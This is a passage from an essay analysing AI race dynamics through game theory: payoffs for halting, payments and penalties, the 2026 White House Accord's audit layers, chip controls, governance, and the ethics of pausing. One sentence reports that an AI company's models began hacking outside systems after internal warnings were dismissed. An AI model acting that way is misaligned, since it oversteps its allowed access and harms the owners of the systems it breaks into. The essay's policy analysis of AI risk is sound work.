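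The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when an agreement needs everyone's consent, because the actor with the lowest opinion of the agreement can block it. Requiring everyone to sign is a good way to find out who wants a halt, but it can also let one mistaken actor prevent a halt that would have benefited all of them.

Critics have questioned how serious the unilateralist's curse is. The discussion of *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the basic model assumes naive actors, who learn nothing from others' restraint. A sensible actor would notice that nobody else had gone ahead and ask why. But in a race, laboratories that would like to stop are still racing, so an optimistic one sees no sign of their doubts unless they state them openly.

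*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that dissidents have often done good and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War. The record of past dissidents is less reassuring for a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

### What truthful reports do to the willing

An honest advisor can tell a willing restrainer which of its rivals would race regardless. Whether this prevents a race or spreads one depends on what the actor would have done without the report. Take the six actors again, each with a 10% chance of being an unconditional racer, and suppose that everyone receives the same truthful reports:

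| Risk of catastrophe | Without reports | If all six are willing (53%) | If at least one is not (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Everyone races | Everyone can hold back | Everyone races |
| 20% | Willing actors hold back | Everyone holds back | Willing actors race too |

When the risk is 11%, the actors are too suspicious to hold back, and the reports can prevent a needless race in 53% of cases. When the risk is 20%, the actors would have held back anyway, so the reports prevent nothing, and in 47% of cases they lead actors who were willing to hold back to race instead.

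An actor is better off knowing that its rival will race, even though the news is bad. With a single rival and a risk of 11%, knowing this improves the actor's payoff from −13.46 to −7.23. Other people may be worse off, since a more crowded race could leave less time for safety work, but the model does not include that effect.

One public report can be enough to stop a spiral between two sides. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear cannot spread if everyone knows one side's preferences. In the earlier example, building costs between 0 and 8, and 5% of governments always build. If everyone learns that A's cost is 3, A has no reason to build, because a 5% chance of facing an aggressive rival leads only governments with costs below 0.88 to build. Any B that isn't one of the 5% knows this and can hold back too. The report has to be public because otherwise A would not know that B had been reassured.

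Partial information may not help. In a model of bargaining before a war, Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen find that complete information brings peace, but making a signal clearer without making it perfect sometimes makes war more likely. In the experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, telling groups how many players of each type they contained did not change the results. So a report that one rival in ten is an unconditional racer may achieve little unless it identifies which one.

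The advisor should also report whether a rival that is going to race would accept a binding halt, so that the actor willing to restrain itself knows whether to offer one.

If clients learned that advisors hid hold-outs to protect a halt, they would also stop believing advisors who said there were none, and the needless races would return.

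## What can still produce restraint when an actor prefers to race?

New evidence of danger may persuade an unconditional racer to stop. If it doesn't, others can change what racing is worth to that actor, keep it from competing, or change who makes its decisions. All of these methods require someone who wants restraint and has the power to bring it about.

### Paying an actor to stop

Suppose two evenly matched actors face the stakes of the running example (winning worth 10, losing −4 and catastrophe −90), but A puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and B puts it at 8%. By their own estimates, A would lose 1.14 from a mutual halt and B would gain 4.44. If B pays A any amount between those two figures in return for a mutual halt, both will prefer the halt to a race. A payment of 2.79 would leave each of them 1.65 better off.

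If both put the risk at 2%, no payment between them can produce a halt. Each would lose 1.14 from halting, and a payment from one to the other cannot reduce their combined loss of 2.28. With these stakes, a deal exists only if their two estimates average more than 3.2%, the Deadlock boundary. If A stayed at 2% and B put the risk at 4%, B would want a halt but would gain only 0.72 from it, less than the 1.14 A would have to be paid to agree.

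Actors who agree about the risk can also reach a deal if one of them is ahead. If both put the risk at 4% and A has a 70% chance of winning, mutual racing is worth 1.97 to A and −3.41 to B, so both would do better if B paid A 2.5 for mutual restraint. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise notes that states' incentives may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and its closest rival. But the weaker side would be paying the stronger one, which a government could find hard to defend at home.

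These calculations assume that the actors can transfer payoffs, so that whatever B gives up is worth as much to A. This holds fairly well for money paid between companies. Governments might offer trade concessions or a share of later profits from AI, but the recipient might value these less than the giver does. In the first example, a deal is still possible as long as A gets at least 26% of the value that B gives up. But someone who wants national supremacy may not accept any offer. An accelerationist who races to save lives might refuse money but welcome large sums for medical research that doesn't need frontier AI.

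A payment also leaves A tempted to cheat. A expects 8.00 from racing alone, so it could take the money and race in secret. B could pay in instalments and stop if A cheated, but B would have to find out in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that build restrictions into the chips. A side that had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions could gain a lead while its rival was still working out how to unlock its own chips.

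Once actors know that racers can be paid to stop, a conditional racer that would have signed an agreement without payment has a reason to pose as an unconditional one.

### Penalties for racing

A government can make racing less attractive without paying anyone. Suppose both actors put the risk at 2%, and each must pay a penalty if it builds superintelligence:

| Penalty | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
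| 0 | 8.00 | 0 | 1.14 | −5.72 | Deadlock |
| 3 | 5.00 | 0 | −1.86 | −5.72 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7.5 | 0.50 | 0 | −6.36 | −5.72 | Chicken |
| 9 | −1.00 | 0 | −7.86 | −5.72 | Restraint is dominant |

A penalty just above 1.14 would make both actors want a binding halt, though neither would stop without one. To stop them without an agreement, the penalty must exceed 8, the whole expected gain from racing alone. A modest penalty is therefore most useful to a government that is also trying to negotiate a treaty.

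Rewards can have the same effect as fines. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a market in which safe developers pay for precautions and unsafe ones move faster. If the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1 and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, an unsafe developer earns 1.4 more per round than a safe one, whatever its rival does. Domingos and Han later used these payoffs in their experiment. A fine or bonus of more than 1.4 would make safety the better choice. The fine costs a government less, because the threat of it is enough, whereas the government would have to pay safe developers the bonus every round.

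Real penalties are less precise. Liability law should make Fudenberg and Koh's firms more willing to pace, because they would then bear some of society's losses. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, and no court would exist after human extinction. Liability therefore works best against accidents that a company could survive. Licensing lets a government refuse permission for a training run before any harm occurs. Audits are a smaller burden on companies, and mainly give courts and licensing agencies evidence about what a company has done.

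### The White House Accord

The main American measure of 2026 uses audits without either liability or licensing. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its main provisions, which require four layers of controls and audits. The Accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in early December:

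| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
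| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January |

These promises are voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it morally binding, so a company that broke its promises would mainly risk embarrassment.

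Nothing in the four layers limits the pace of development. A company may train models as large and as fast as it likes, and may hand any amount of the research to AI. It must fix the problems that its controls reveal, which could delay a particular model, but Zuckerberg and Huang already recommend fixing them. The Accord begins from Zuckerberg's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". He could therefore sign the same document as Amodei, and neither signature would show whether the signer would accept a slowdown.

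Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished. Amodei's description is fair if outside auditors gain enough access to verify a limit on pace later. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but a law that kept the present terms unchanged would require companies to be more careful while still allowing them to race.

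### A government that wants to race

Stronger penalties would have to come from a government that wants restraint. Basu sums up the American government's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

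A government with Deadlock preferences would lose by penalising only its own companies. If the United States put the risk at 2% and stopped its developers while China continued, it would move from P to S and lose 6.86. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, objected that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A joint penalty would avoid that problem but require a treaty. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had turned down cooperation with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with Xi.

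Even a government that favours restraint has reason to be wary of acting alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that domestic pacing rules can raise global risk. If the rules slow the leading country late in the race, its rival can catch up when both have very capable systems, and two evenly matched rivals may compete harder than a leader and a distant follower.

American states can act when the federal government won't. On 3 September, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond, so they asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it. They did not want the framework to replace government action. A negotiated framework would restrain only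 the companies willing to sign it, while a state law could also penalise a company that refuses to sign but does business in that state. However, Congress could override the state law, and no state can penalise a foreign government.

### Denying a hold-out the chips it needs

Frontier AI requires huge numbers of advanced chips, so a coalition that controls the supply can hold an actor back without its consent. This control can extend to chips that the actor uses remotely. Chinese laboratories had been using data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). One of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the gap between its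 major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

Denying a hold-out chips can change what it wants as well as what it can do. An actor that puts the risk at 2% and has even odds of winning is in Deadlock. If a lack of chips cut its chance of winning below about 42%, it would prefer a mutual halt. At a 30% chance, mutual racing would be worth −1.60 to it, down from 1.14 at even odds.

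But the other side's chance would rise to 70%, and mutual racing would be worth 3.88 to it. By this reasoning, the American rule gives China more reason to accept a halt and the United States less reason to offer one. A coalition that wanted restraint would also stop its own development and offer chips for other uses to any hold-out that joined. The November rule came with no matching limit on American companies, so it serves a country that wants to win the race at least as well as one that wants to end it.

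Denying a rival chips can also intensify the rivalry. It gives the rival a strong reason to make its own, and once it succeeds, the coalition loses its main source of pressure. Chinese officials already describe America's policy as a bid for technological hegemony, and they might come to value defeat at −10 instead of −4. At even odds and a risk of 2%, holding back while America raced would then leave China 9.8 worse off than racing too, up from 6.86. China might be more willing to sign a verified halt but less willing to slow down first.

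This method is more promising against a single company or a small country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to bring in other developers, or to suppress their work until it posed no threat. The two governments would first have to know where the chips are. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a scenario in which each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in the audited facilities. If either country is the hold-out, the coalition lacks one of the two members it needs most.

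### Changing who decides

A country or company can come to prefer restraint without anyone changing their mind if different people start making its decisions. Suppose an ordinary citizen would gain 4 if their country won the race, lose 4 if it lost, and suffer as much as anyone from a catastrophe. With even odds of winning, the gain and loss cancel out, so the citizen prefers a mutual halt however small the risk of catastrophe. The country's leader might gain far more from victory and therefore prefer to race.

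Elections can bring a government's preferences closer to those of its citizens. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. However, voters choose candidates on many issues at once, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. Such a pause would have to survive several American elections, any of which could put an unconditional racer in office.

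Company boards have formal power over chief executives but cannot always use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had complained about his candour, not the pace of development, but the episode shows that employees can defeat a board. Directors have even less power over a founder who holds a majority of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. The board committees that the Accord requires will oversee safety controls, but the Accord gives them no authority over the pace of development.

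Investors could restrain a company if they also owned shares in its rivals, since they would gain nothing when one took business from another. That would help in a prisoner's dilemma but not in Deadlock, where the companies' combined profits are also higher if all of them race. An investor who owned a slice of the whole economy would have more reason to prefer restraint, because they would share in the losses outside those companies. In the earlier example where a race earns two companies a billion dollars each and costs everyone else ten billion, someone who owned 1% of everything would gain $20 million and lose $100 million.

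Few investors in AI companies are likely to make that calculation. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expects public shareholders to make caution harder. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and they may be just as impatient.

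Employees know the dangers best, but they may not have the power to stop them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees have more influence when many threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. That threat will weaken as AI takes over more of their work, so staff who want restraint have a reason to press for it soon.

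### Who has the right to stop a race?

All of these methods except payments restrain an actor against its will, and an unconditional racer can reasonably ask what gives anyone the right to restrain it.

Critics of an actor that prefers to race can argue that the race endangers people who never agreed to it. Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma have their own reason to seek limits, but two companies in Deadlock don't, so neither will protect the public. A 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 160 million deaths on average. Airlines and nuclear plants need permission before they expose the public to much smaller dangers. Permission matters even more here because no company could compensate anyone after an extinction. On this view, even racers who are neither greedy nor mistaken about their own interests aren't entitled to risk other people's lives for their own gain.

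Accelerationists can answer that a halt also harms bystanders. If AI would cure a fatal disease, the patients who die during a pause did not agree to the delay. Healthy voters may outnumber them, and people in poor countries, who could gain the most from cheap medical advice, have no vote in American elections. On this view, a government that blocks a cure is as responsible for the resulting harm as a company that takes a risk.

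The two sides can compare their claims in lives. The assumption most favourable to speed is that AI would immediately prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year. A one-year halt would then save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk were 2%, a halt that removed it completely would save lives on balance only if it lasted less than 2.6 years. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the limit would be 26 years. These figures leave out future generations, and counting them would favour a much longer halt.

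The accelerationists' reply is therefore a serious argument against long halts, at least when the risk is low, but not for letting the racers decide. In a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author wrote that laboratory heads may well take life extension into account. Patients also have a large personal stake in the outcome, but only the laboratory heads can act on theirs without asking anyone.

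A legislature could hear from both groups and still choose speed, which would give accelerationists a much better claim to proceed. But its decision would bind only its own citizens, and a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. Foreigners have the same complaint against a coalition that denies chips to others while racing ahead itself, because it exposes them to the danger it claims to prevent. The coalition would have a stronger right to enforce its limits if it accepted them too.
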